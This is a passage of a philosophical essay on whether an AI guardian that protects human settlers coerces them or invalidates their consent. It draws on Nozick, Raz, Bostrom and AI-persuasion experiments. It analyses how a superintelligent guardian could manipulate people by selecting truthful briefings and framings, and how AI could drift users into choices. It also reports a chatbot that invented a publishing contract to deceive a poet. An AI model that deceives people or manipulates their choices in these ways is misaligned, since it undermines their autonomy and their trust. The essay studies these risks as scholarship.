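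| Anderson | Coercion if the guardian controls all medical care | Usually not coercion, but it may be if the guardian blocks every other source | Coercion if the guardian uses force to keep them off better land |

The proposal to withdraw medical care looks coercive on most of these accounts. Wertheimer's is the exception if the hospital was a gift that the guardian was free to take back. A case that Zimmerman borrows from Daniel Lyons counts against this exception. A donor who has supported a college for years threatens to stop unless it admits more women. He doesn't owe the college anything, and his demand may be just, but Zimmerman thinks his threat is plainly coercive. If that is right, the guardian can coerce the settlers by withdrawing something they had no right to.

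Raz's test gives different results for different settlers, even when the guardian makes them the same proposal. A healthy twenty-year-old who turned down the hospital would still have plenty to choose from, but a woman whose kidneys have failed would not.

Whether the guardian's offer of the new medicine is coercive depends on why the settlers can't make it themselves. Suppose the guardian has banned private biology laboratories to prevent engineered plagues. This makes it the only supplier, like the man who bought up the penicillin. But it also resembles the prosecutor who brought a charge he believed in, because it closed the laboratories for safety and not to gain power over anyone. Zimmerman's remarks about intention suggest that the offer is not coercive if the guardian would have banned the laboratories anyway. The settlers could not check this, because they cannot know the guardian's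 motives. The guardian could remove the doubt by never attaching conditions to goods that its own bans have made scarce.

The accounts disagree most about the offer of barren land. If the land was always a desert and other people fairly own everything better, the guardian is like the factory owner who merely found the man on the beach. Zimmerman would say it does not coerce the settlers, though it might be exploiting them. If the guardian first moved them off good land, it is like the kidnapper. Anderson would ask what stops the settlers from planting crops on better land. He points out that people denied goods by decree can often just take them unless somebody stops them. If the guardian's machines would turn the settlers back, its offer depends on force, even if the guardian never mentions force when making it.

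Raz's test requires that people have an adequate range of good options, but that range doesn't have to include the particular option they want. The settlers would dislike this result, because a settler who stays could have an adequate range, with a thousand careers open to her, and still have no decent option of living free of the guardian.

The guardian might say that it is only warning the settlers about the desert. Anderson argues in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that someone who bluffs about harm he will cause is likely to commit a different and worse wrong than someone who falsely warns of harm from another source. Threats and warnings are hard to tell apart when the speaker could irrigate the desert in a week. The land will stay barren partly because the guardian has decided not to irrigate it. This decision falls short of preventing the settlers from farming the land, but the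 guardian can't describe the barrenness as something outside its control.

### Preventing an act without threatening anyone

All three proposals leave it possible to refuse. The Sysop's error messages would not, because they block the forbidden act itself.

On Nozick's analysis this isn't coercion, because coercion needs a threat and a person who gives in to it. H. J. McCloskey agreed, arguing that people under force don't act at all but have things happen to them. J. R. Lucas had taken a broader view in 1966. As Anderson quotes him, someone uses force against a man who is prevented, despite all his efforts, from doing something that he wants to do and "otherwise could have done by himself alone". A guardian that disables a settler's home-made laser meets this definition, but one that refuses to have its machines build him a laser doesn't, because he couldn't have built one alone. The difference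 disappears if the guardian has also banned every other machine.

Anderson calls prevention the main form of coercion, because a person who can stop nearly everything you do can also make you do what he wants. But he allows that purely defensive measures, which block an attack without disabling the attacker more broadly, need not be coercive. He also reserves the word "force" for physical means used on a human body. So in his terms, blocking one laser is probably neither coercion nor force. But a ban on all private laboratories shuts people out of a whole range of activity, most of which would never have hurt anyone. If the guardian enforces the ban by prevention, that looks like coercion even though nobody has made a threat.

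Prevention takes away freedom whether or not we call it coercion. Zimmerman notes that coercion is slightly awkward for theories of freedom, because a robbery victim who hands over her wallet is doing what she most wants to do in the circumstances. Prevention doesn't raise this problem, because the person can't do the thing even if he wants to. The theories differ about people who never try. Under one kind of theory, a settler is unfree to build a laser even if the idea never occurs to him, while under another he is unfree only if he wants to build one and can't.

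There is a good case that prevention is less objectionable than punishment. If a guardian stops an arsonist's match from lighting, he goes home and no house burns, whereas punishment sends him to prison after the fire. Arthur Ripstein describes a tradition, going back to John Stuart Mill, in which coercion interferes with liberty by imposing a burden that the person would not otherwise have borne. Pure prevention imposes hardly any burden except the loss of the act itself. Raz observed that criminal penalties invade autonomy indiscriminately, since a prisoner loses nearly all his pursuits along with the one that the law forbids. He thought there was no practical way to restrict only people's worst options, but a guardian might have one. Prevention also avoids playing on people's fears. In Zimmerman's account, one Kantian objection to coercion is that the coercer uses the victim's preferences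 as a mere means to his own ends, and a guardian doesn't use anyone's preferences when it stops a match from lighting.

Prevention is arguably worse than a threat because a person can defy a threat. In December 1955, Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Montgomery, Alabama, and the police arrested her. A bus built so that she could not sit there would have enforced the same rule, but there would have been no arrest to protest. People also break good rules for good reasons. A man may break into a closed pharmacy to get insulin for his daughter, and a court can excuse him afterwards. A guardian that makes it impossible to break rules has to recognise such exceptions in advance. Prevention also makes it impossible to find out how many people would have been willing to go to prison for breaking a rule.

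The value of being able to disobey a rule depends on the act it forbids and on how likely the rule is to be mistaken. That ability is worth almost nothing when the rule forbids a self-copying machine that could kill everyone, because a single violation could do so. It is worth much more when the rule covers what medicines people may take or what they may do to their own brains, since a guardian could easily be wrong about these and one person's mistake would not end the world. A guardian could therefore prevent mass killing but leave people able to break its other rules and take the consequences. Yudkowsky's Sysop was meant to prevent every violation of rights, even in doubtful cases like the manufactured girlfriend.

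### Amodei's "opt-out problem"

Refusing can also become a greater disadvantage without anyone making a threat or blocking anything. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, raised this possibility in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. Under the heading "The opt-out problem", he worried that some people would turn down the benefits of AI, much as opponents of vaccines turn down vaccines. He was writing about powerful AI in general rather than a guardian, so the people he had in mind are refusing services.

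Amodei feared a vicious circle in which the people who are worst at making decisions might refuse the technologies that would help them decide better. They would then fall further behind and might become a "dystopian underclass". He called this a difficult problem because he doesn't think it is ethical to coerce people. He suggested improving the public's understanding of science, perhaps with help from AI, and suspected that the problem would fade with time.

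In the essay, Amodei's "dream scenario" for developing countries is economic growth of 20% a year, which would make incomes about six times higher after ten years and thirty-eight times higher after twenty. A woman who refused to take part and went on earning the same amount would be no worse off than before. Under most of the theories above, she would not be coerced, because nobody has proposed anything to her or is keeping her from a better position. In practice she would probably become worse off in absolute terms too, since her neighbours could outbid her for land and the last doctor who worked without AI might retire. These losses would count under Raz's test, which doesn't depend on whether anyone intended them.

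Amodei took comfort from history, writing that protests against technology have been "more bark than bite" and that most people eventually adopt health and consumer technologies when the choice is an individual one. But people might adopt a technology because they have come to like it or because life without it has become too hard, and adoption figures look the same in both cases. Someone who buys a smartphone because her bank has closed its branches may not have changed her mind about smartphones. If refusal of AI fades, we won't know from that alone whether the refusers were persuaded or worn down.

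The comparison with the Luddites, which Amodei also makes, is open to dispute. Brookings' *we should all be luddites* argues that the original Luddites were skilled workers who did not hate technology itself. They smashed weaving machines because they saw a few owners, backed by the state, using the machines to take control of their livelihoods. If people object to AI for the same reason, teaching them science won't satisfy them. The settlers may want the new medicine very much and object only to the sensors that come with it. The guardian could meet that objection by changing the terms on which it offers the medicine.

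North (2025) raises a similar worry in a passage-by-passage reply to Amodei, who had said that markets tend to lower the cost of valuable technologies. North answered that plutocrats were emerging quickly and that several of their empires dominated their sectors financially and mentally. Someone in that position can set terms that customers have little power to refuse, even if the price is low.

Amodei returned to the subject of an underclass in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, he now warned that AI could outcompete people of lower cognitive ability across many professions at once and leave them unemployed or badly paid. People could end up in this underclass even if they had accepted everything AI offered them, so better scientific education would not keep them out of it.

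Amodei's refusal to coerce people rules out forcing AI on them, but it leaves open how much anyone should do to keep life without AI bearable. If the last clinic without AI closes because it has too few patients, nobody has threatened those patients. But a government or a guardian could pay to keep the clinic open, so how hard it is to refuse AI would depend partly on whether either chose to.

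## Whether agreement or refusal can be genuine when the guardian persuades better

Suppose the guardian keeps the last clinic open, threatens nobody and never lies. The 5,000 settlers still have to decide whether to stay under its protection, and somebody has to tell them what leaving would involve. The guardian knows the most about this, and it would probably be much better than any human at explaining it and at predicting how each settler would react to an explanation. The settlers' decision might then depend more on how the guardian described the choice than on what they wanted.

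### What makes consent valid

Medical ethics usually sets three conditions for valid consent. Patients must be competent, meaning able to understand the decision and reason about it. They must have the relevant information. They must also decide voluntarily, without another person controlling the choice. A delirious man cannot validly agree to an operation, and neither can a woman whose surgeon has hidden the death rate or whose brother has threatened her. Refusals have to meet the same conditions. A guardian that tested people's competence only when they asked to leave would make refusing harder than agreeing.

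Hardly any real choice meets these conditions perfectly. In a University of Oxford (2026) interview about consent to sex, the interviewer remarks that unjust circumstances are pretty much the circumstances of the world. If every inequality made consent invalid, almost nobody would ever have consented to anything. So to judge whether the settlers' answer is genuine, we need to know how the guardian's cleverness affects it, not just that the guardian is cleverer than they are.

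Manipulation can undermine voluntariness, as threats do. Following earlier writers, Ji's *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes manipulation as influence that covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Stuart Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) gives an example that involves no threats or lies. An ageing billionaire wants to divide his money among his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family photo albums. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet can influence who gets the money by putting the best pictures of one grandnephew on top, even though every picture is genuine.

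It is hard to say exactly where manipulation begins, and Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, suspects that there is no principled line. People tend to call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't. He thinks the idea of manipulation also depends on a mistaken intuition that a person's free choices have no earlier causes, so an AI that could trace those causes in detail might find little use for it. Byrnes wants a definition precise enough to build into a machine, but we can judge the valet with a much looser one. We can ask whether he picked the photographs for their effect on the billionaire's will, and whether the billionaire would have objected if he had known.

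### The framing argument

Armstrong concludes more generally that if an AI could convince anyone of anything in a gentle, enjoyable hour of conversation, banning tricks and threats would be pointless, because the AI could get the same result by permitted means.

Suppose the guardian can choose among several briefings to give a settler, all truthful and complete enough to count as honest. If she would answer "stay" after reading any of them, the guardian cannot change her answer by choosing among them. But if some would lead her to stay and others to leave, and the guardian knows which, it chooses her answer when it chooses her briefing. She is competent, everything she has read is true and nobody has threatened her, so she seems to meet all three conditions.

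Suppose the guardian writes two briefings containing the same facts. One opens with how many children die in places without its hospitals and ends with what its sensors record. The other opens with a week of recordings from one family's kitchen and ends with the hospitals. The guardian predicts that 80% of the 5,000 settlers would stay after reading the hospital briefing, but only 30% after reading the kitchen briefing, so at least 2,500 settlers' answers would depend on which briefing they read. If nobody would leave after the hospital briefing but stay after the kitchen one, then 1,500 would stay and 1,000 would leave whichever they read, and their answers are their own in a way that the other 2,500 are not. By sending different briefings to different people, the guardian could get any result between 30% and 80%.

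People do sometimes respond this strongly to wording. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, but only 22% preferred it when it was described as letting 400 people die. *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions* counts this among the best-known findings about how context influences decisions.

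Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, warns against assuming that every choice is so easy to sway, because large, reliable framing effects are hard to find and at least one famous effect shrinks as people gain trading experience. A settler who has argued about sensors for twenty years may give the same answer whatever she reads. But the guardian could search millions of honest briefings for the one that would change her answer, whereas psychologists have tested only a small number of wordings on strangers.

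One reply is that somebody has to present the information in some order, so the guardian can't be at fault for picking one. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has used this kind of argument to defend "nudges", which change how people encounter a choice without changing their options. He thinks nudges are inevitable because every choice has some kind of frame. Koralus answers that all old cities have a layout, but many grew up gradually without a planner, so having a layout doesn't make urban planning inevitable. Likewise, the settlers could learn about leaving from neighbours, newspapers and people who have tried it. Their choice would still have a frame, but neither the guardian nor anyone else would have arranged it to produce a particular answer.

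Another reply distinguishes predicting an answer from steering someone towards it. A teacher may know that a pupil will lose his faith after reading Darwin and assign the book only because it is good biology. In the comments on Armstrong's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano made intent the test. He would ask his AI what it was trying to achieve in a conversation. If it said it wanted him to believe something, he would tell it to stop, and an AI hiding its purpose would have to keep up an elaborate set of lies.

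Wei Dai, another commenter, thought an honest AI could still mislead people. It might have a biased understanding of moral philosophy and present its arguments so clearly that they were very convincing. The user could ask many questions, get honest answers and notice nothing wrong. A guardian that overrated safety and underrated privacy could mislead the settlers in this way without meaning to.

Byrnes considers an AI that doesn't care what people end up wanting, and thinks this fits our intuitions about manipulation well. He rejects the idea because an AI can't explain something new and difficult without caring whether the listener understands it, and what people believe affects what they want. The guardian might avoid part of this difficulty by caring only whether the settlers could correctly answer questions about the hospitals and the sensors. But they might be able to do that after reading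 either briefing. If the guardian then chose a briefing by tossing a coin, it would no longer control the result, but whether 2,500 people agreed or refused would depend on the coin. Their decisions would be more their own if they had read both briefings.

The guardian may not be indifferent to what people choose. In Yudkowsky's *User manipulation*, an AI that takes instructions from users expects to do better when the instructions are easier, so by default it has a reason to influence the users. The guardian may likewise have a reason to persuade people to accept sensors, since protecting 5,000 people who accept them is easier than protecting 5,000 who refuse. A settler's refusal is therefore somewhat better evidence of what she wants than her agreement would be. If she leaves when the guardian wants her to stay, it either failed to persuade her or didn't try. This inference fails if the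 guardian secretly wants her to leave.

### When people don't answer

Some settlers will never reply to the guardian's letter. The guardian has to treat their silence as either acceptance or refusal, and its choice is the *default*, the option people get if they do nothing.

In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed, compared with 82% when they had to opt out. When there was no default and everyone had to choose, 79% agreed. They found a much larger gap between European countries. In Germany, where people had to opt in, 12% were on record as consenting, while in Austria, where they had to opt out, over 99% were. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that actual donations were only about 16% higher under opt-out rules. Austrians who had never thought about organ donation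 counted as consenting, so the 99% figure doesn't show how many would have agreed if someone had asked them.

Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies of defaults, covering 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. For example, if half of a group would opt in to something, roughly three-quarters would keep it if they had to opt out. Results varied widely, and in some studies the default had no effect or backfired. Koralus also cites researchers who argue that no evidence for nudges remains after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. They assessed nudges of every kind, so their conclusion may not hold for defaults, but it is a reason to distrust the exact size of the average effect.

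The guardian could avoid setting a default by requiring everyone to answer. Koralus notes that some people would find this illiberal, and that nobody would have enough attention to make every choice in life this way. It seems a small imposition for a single decision about who protects the settlement. Somebody else would still have to answer for infants.

### Experiments on persuasion by AI

Chatbots already persuade better than skilled humans, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.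 The human persuaders included debating champions, who helped to pick the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
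| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. They improved slightly, but not enough to rule out chance. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

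The AI seems to have been more persuasive mainly because it could say more. It sent 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Groups that made more checkable claims persuaded more, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of the partner's claims were false. The settlers may be no better than these participants at noticing a misleading briefing, though a guardian that told only the truth would have less to gain from their failure to notice.

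A year earlier, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested how persuasive 19 models were with 76,977 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. One of their methods resembles a guardian choosing among briefings. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. *Artificial Influence* (2023) compared this kind of selection to having a team of speechwriters and using whichever speech would work best. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open-source models but only about 0.6 points to that of leading commercial ones. Hackenburg and his co-authors think choosing from a wider range of replies would probably work better.

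Giving the chatbots personal information about the listener helped even less, raising their effect by only 0.4 points on average. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the research on this as conflicting, since another team found that messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive. The framing argument depends on the guardian knowing how each settler will respond, and the evidence so far is mixed on whether such knowledge gives much power.

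We can't infer from these experiments how persuasive a superintelligence would be. They measured average shifts in opinion, or gifts of up to £1, and nobody had to decide whether to leave home. In the 2025 study, a tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. At that rate, another 20 points would take more than twelve tenfold increases. But two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because of how OpenAI had trained them after the initial training, so size is a poor guide to what better methods could do. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention theories that there are hard limits to how far anyone can be persuaded. If those theories are right, a superintelligence might soon reach the limit, and being cleverer would then make it no more persuasive. The guardian in the framing argument can know in advance what answer a particular person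 will give and choose that answer, which no experimenter has attempted to do.

### The "illusion of opting"

Ji is less concerned with single conversations than with how AI shapes what people think their lives could be. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. People "opt" when they recognize a large, often irreversible decision as their own and are aware of the life they are giving up. They "convert" when someone coerces them into a new outlook, and they "drift" when they take small steps into a new life without noticing that they are committing themselves. Ji argues that AI can make converting and drifting look like opting. He calls this the "illusion of opting" and says it can arise even when people have plenty of options.

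One of Ji's examples is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poetry. Over several months, a chatbot praised his poems, promised him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan and told him where to meet an agent. It had invented the contract and the meeting. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation. Ordinary deception explains this case well enough. Ji's other example is closer to his point. A student picks computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, but AI is also changing the entry-level jobs she hopes to get.

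Settlers could accept the guardian's hospitals one year, its schools another and its advice on careers after that. If the guardian asked fifty years later whether they would like to leave, almost everyone might say no. Their answer might be sincere and well informed, but by then few of them could picture another life. Ji wants AI systems to admit what they can't predict about such choices, take account of people's circumstances, and help restore the alternatives that their advice has closed off.

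His argument is conceptual, and he offers no way to measure whether somebody has opted or drifted. He accepts that families, teachers and markets also shape what people aspire to, but objects that AI can compress this slow, open-ended influence into a single path that feels like the person's own idea. That seems plausible for someone whose only adviser is a guardian, but less obvious for someone who also has sceptical friends, which suggests that some practical protections might help.

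### Protecting the choice

Kumar (2024), in *Consent across power differentials*, explains why such protections are hard to design. He asks how someone with great control over another person could respect that person's wishes, even when acting out of genuine love. A babysitter, for example, may know from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in each setting. She can influence, perhaps by accident, any sign she uses to check that she is respecting the child's wishes. A commenter on Kumar's piece thought the only real remedy was to avoid great differences in power, which the settlers cannot do while they live under a guardian.

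The settlers could start by hiring independent advisers to check the guardian's facts and write a rival briefing on what it left out. The advisers could do this without out-arguing the guardian, which would be hard, since even coached debating champions could not out-argue a chatbot. The briefing would help more if the settlers read it last, so that the guardian could not answer it. But the guardian might predict human advisers as easily as it predicts the settlers. An AI adviser as capable as the guardian would be harder to predict, but it would be a second superintelligence, which some guardians exist to prevent.

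The evidence for waiting periods is better. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month. A month's delay may therefore be too short, but after a year most of the effect might have worn off. These figures come from people who had moved on to other things, and researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. If the guardian talks to the settlers every day during the waiting period, the delay could make the problem worse.

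Limiting contact therefore makes sense as well. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to about the same message length and writing speed as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. But it was still about as persuasive as a champion, and a superintelligence might be very persuasive in fifty well-chosen words. A stricter limit would address the framing argument directly. If the guardian may send only one of two standard texts, it can get at most two different answers from each settler by choosing between them. If other people write a single text that goes to everyone, the guardian has no choice of briefing. But it would still run the hospitals and could change the settlers' minds through its effects on their lives.

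Asking people repeatedly can reveal whether their answer depends on the briefing. A woman who says "leave" in three different years, after reading three different accounts, probably means it. But how the guardian counts the answers also matters. Suppose a settler who has left has a 10% chance each year of agreeing to come back, and one agreement is enough to bind her. After ten annual invitations, there is about a 65% chance that she has agreed at least once. If the guardian had to hear the same answer three years running, it would gain much less from asking her in a bad week.

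Asking the settlers again also achieves little unless they can act on a new answer, so they need a right to change their minds. Kumar thinks consent requires room for recourse and for realising things nobody could have anticipated at the start. Ji likewise asks for second chances when a path AI recommended turns out badly. A settler who could return after leaving, or leave after returning, would lose less if the guardian had misled her, even if nobody ever found out.

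This right to reverse the decision is least useful to the people whom the guardian has influenced most. Byrnes notes that a brainwashed person is, by definition, happy to have been brainwashed, and such a person would never ask for a reversal. Christiano thought an AI should follow its user's current wishes, but Wei Dai objected that nothing would then push a wrongly persuaded user back towards her original view. Settlers could partly protect themselves by writing down their reasons in a letter before they hear from the guardian and giving it to a friend. If a settler later changed her mind, the letter couldn't show whether she had learned something or the guardian had worn her down, but it would give the friend a reason to ask her what had changed.

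## When one person's refusal endangers others

Suppose a settler has heard every side, waited a year and talked to the friend who holds her letter, and she still refuses the guardian's protection. The guardian can usually respect this genuine refusal without putting anyone else at risk if she is only turning down a medical check-up. But if she is refusing a ban on machines that build microbes, people who have never met her will share the risk without being asked.

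### Spencer's passive refuser

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer made a bold case for opting out in *The Right to Ignore the State*, a chapter of his book *Social Statics* (1851). His "law of equal freedom" allows people to do whatever they like as long as they don't infringe anyone else's equal freedom. From this he concluded that a citizen may "drop connection with the state", giving up its protection and refusing to pay for it.

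To reach this conclusion, Spencer had to show that leaving the state infringes nobody's freedom. He thought it self-evident that the refuser's position is passive, and that "whilst passive he cannot become an aggressor". He also had a low opinion of the state, which he said "employs evil weapons to subjugate evil".

But passive people can be dangerous, like the settler with untreated tuberculosis. Spencer's premise also covers people only while they stay passive. A woman who stops paying taxes is passive, but she no longer is if she then builds a bomb in her shed. The Online Library of Liberty's *The Best of the OLL No. 22* describes Spencer's right as belonging to non-violent individuals. In 1851 it mattered little that nobody could tell in advance who would be non-violent, because a man with a musket could kill only a few neighbours before somebody stopped him.

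Spencer's argument therefore supports the settlers' request to go without medical help, at least when they aren't infectious. It may also support their request to live without sensors, since staying unobserved is passive too, but it doesn't support their request for no bans on what they build.

Spencer left the chapter out of his revised edition of 1892. When the anarchist publisher Freedom Press reprinted *The Right to Ignore the State* in 1913, it warned readers about the omission but objected in the preface that Spencer had repudiated his arguments without answering them. That complaint is fair, because an author's change of mind doesn't refute his earlier argument. The problem with Spencer's argument is its premise about passivity.

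### Nozick's independents

Robert Nozick took the danger seriously in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a territory without a state, where people hire private agencies to protect their rights and one agency comes to dominate. A few people, the *independents*, don't hire it and enforce their rights themselves. He suggested this might have happened in America if colonists had not driven Native Americans off their land and some of the Native Americans had declined to join colonial society.

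Suppose an independent believes that one of the agency's clients stole his horse, and sets out to punish him. He may have the wrong man. The agency could try to keep independents off its clients' land, but that would leave its territory full of holes, and it wouldn't stop independents who had helicopters or weapons that reached across the boundary. The agency could instead punish independents afterwards for any mistakes, but by then an innocent client might be dead. So it wants to stop them beforehand, even though some of them would have punished only the guilty.

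Nozick asked why we forbid harmful acts at all, when we could allow them and make people compensate their victims. Full compensation leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened. One of his answers is that people would live in fear. Someone who hears that a man broke his arm and won $2,000 may think him lucky. But if a stranger tells her that he may break her arm next month and will pay her $2,000 if he does, she will spend the month afraid. Everyone else who hears of such offers will be afraid too, and nobody will compensate them. Another answer is that some injuries may be impossible to compensate, and an attacker may be unable to afford the compensation for others.

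Forbidding every risk would be absurd, however, because it would rule out mining and railways. A risk could instead count as a rights violation when the probability of harm multiplied by its size passes some threshold. But in the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny is a violation, which suggests a threshold of one penny. A one-in-a-million chance of doing $10,000 of damage has that expected cost, so such a low threshold would forbid much of ordinary life. Nozick admitted that he knew of no satisfactory way to set the threshold.

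Nozick proposed a *principle of compensation* instead. His example is a man with epilepsy whom the law forbids to drive. The man might have driven all his life without hurting anyone, and in a society built around cars the ban is a serious handicap. Nozick held that other people may forbid him to drive for their own safety, but only if they make up for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. They owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, because giving that up doesn't disadvantage him compared with other people.

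The compensation covers only the disadvantage, so people can't charge whatever others would pay to be safe from them. Nozick compared such charges to a protection racket, whose customers would be just as well off if the racketeers didn't exist. If the settlers offered to give up a stock of deadly viruses for ten billion dollars, the guardian would not owe them that amount.

Nozick then applied the principle to the independents. If one of them decides who is guilty by reading tea leaves, anyone may stop him in self-defence, even if he does it only once in ten years. The dominant agency may therefore forbid unreliable enforcement against its clients, and because it is the strongest, its view of what is reliable prevails. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains the ban by the risk of open conflict, or just the fear of it. The ban leaves the independents unable to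 defend their rights against the agency's clients, so the agency must compensate them. The cheapest way is usually to protect them against those clients itself, charging them whatever they save by not doing the work themselves, and the result looks very much like a small state.

This is an odd way to compensate someone who objected to having a protector. It suits an independent who wants to be safe and doesn't mind who protects him, but does nothing for one who wanted to be responsible for himself.

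### Rothbard's objection and a reply

In *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State* (1977), the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard rejected both the prohibition and the compensation. He held that people may use force only against someone who is committing or directly threatening aggression. If fear of what somebody might do were enough to justify force, he saw no limit on its use, since the authorities could lock up anybody in a group with a high crime rate. *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, raises a related doubt by questioning whether there is any right against fear. If there isn't, a man does not wrong his neighbours merely by frightening them.

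As for compensation, Rothbard thought no outsider can measure what another person has lost. We learn what something is worth to its owner from the price she freely accepts, but the agency doesn't wait for her to accept one. A single convinced anarchist might consider any payment too small. In practice the agency would set the amount, because it is the stronger party.

Nozick could answer the point about risk with the example of Russian roulette. A man who points a revolver with one loaded chamber at somebody's head and pulls the trigger will do no harm five times out of six, but nobody thinks his victim has to wait until the gun fires before she defends herself. He is already doing something to her, whereas a young man who lives on a street with a high crime rate isn't doing anything to anyone. Somebody who grows an engineered plague in his flat, whatever he intends to do with it, is much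 more like the man with the revolver. Rothbard might even agree and call the plague a direct threat. Rothbard's rule also works best when the defenders will survive the first attack, and in this case they might not.

I think this reply answers Rothbard when it's used to justify stopping a particular dangerous activity. It doesn't justify watching everyone who might take up that activity, and his worry about having no place to stop still holds for that kind of surveillance.

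The reply about compensation is weaker. Nozick expected compensation to discourage needless bans, because people won't be willing to pay for a ban that costs those it restricts more than it benefits everyone else. That might restrain a village that had to raise the money itself. But a guardian that ran most of the world's factories could easily compensate 5,000 people for almost any ban, so somebody else would have to judge whether the ban was necessary. Rothbard's complaint about the stronger party is more serious for a guardian than for a private agency.

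Rothbard had a historical objection too. If protection naturally tended towards a single agency, he argued, some state should have grown out of voluntary subscriptions, and he could find none. His essay in Mises Daily quotes Thomas Paine's guess that the first king was "the principal ruffian of some restless gang". A guardian might start no better if its makers installed it without asking everyone, as Goertzel expected them to. Nozick's story about how a protector could arise without violating anyone's rights would not justify that guardian, though his principles could still limit what it did afterwards. According to the encyclopedia's main entry, *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he later wrote that a society should force people only to respect a set of negative rights, which are rights against interference. A guardian that followed this rule could stop the settlers from endangering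 others but could not make them accept its medicine.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nozick's independents could each harm a few people at a time. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if one person could destroy a city. He compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

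The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone opposes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

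He distinguishes four types of vulnerability. An exemption for 5,000 people would matter in some of them and hardly at all in others.

| Type | What goes wrong | Would exempting the settlement matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1, "easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Yes, if even one settler would do it |
| Type-2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful states gain by attacking first | Only if the settlers had weapons like a state's |
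| Type-2b, "worse global warming" | Huge numbers of people each do a little damage for private gain | Hardly, because their share of the damage is tiny |
| Type-0, "surprising strangelets" | A technology has a hidden danger that its users don't suspect | Yes, if the settlers run the fatal experiment |

Whether one exemption defeats the protection depends on how much damage a single use of the technology can do. Bostrom compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. Most cities would probably survive if the project produced one small nuclear bomb, but one successful group could kill billions if it produced a germ that had to be released only once. A guardian that watched 99.9999% of humanity would still leave about 8,000 people unwatched, and any five of them could be the group that makes the germ.

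For dangers like these, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag around the neck, given the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag", with cameras and microphones that upload encrypted video and sound. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can ask for an explanation or send a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors are watching. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, which is less than 1% of world output.

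He also considers a country that refuses to monitor its citizens because it values privacy. If a germ could kill billions, he thinks it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the means to prevent its release, and he compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. The settlement would be in the same position. But he allows for "whatever other mechanisms" would prevent malicious use almost perfectly, so a state or settlement might not need continuous surveillance if something else worked as well.

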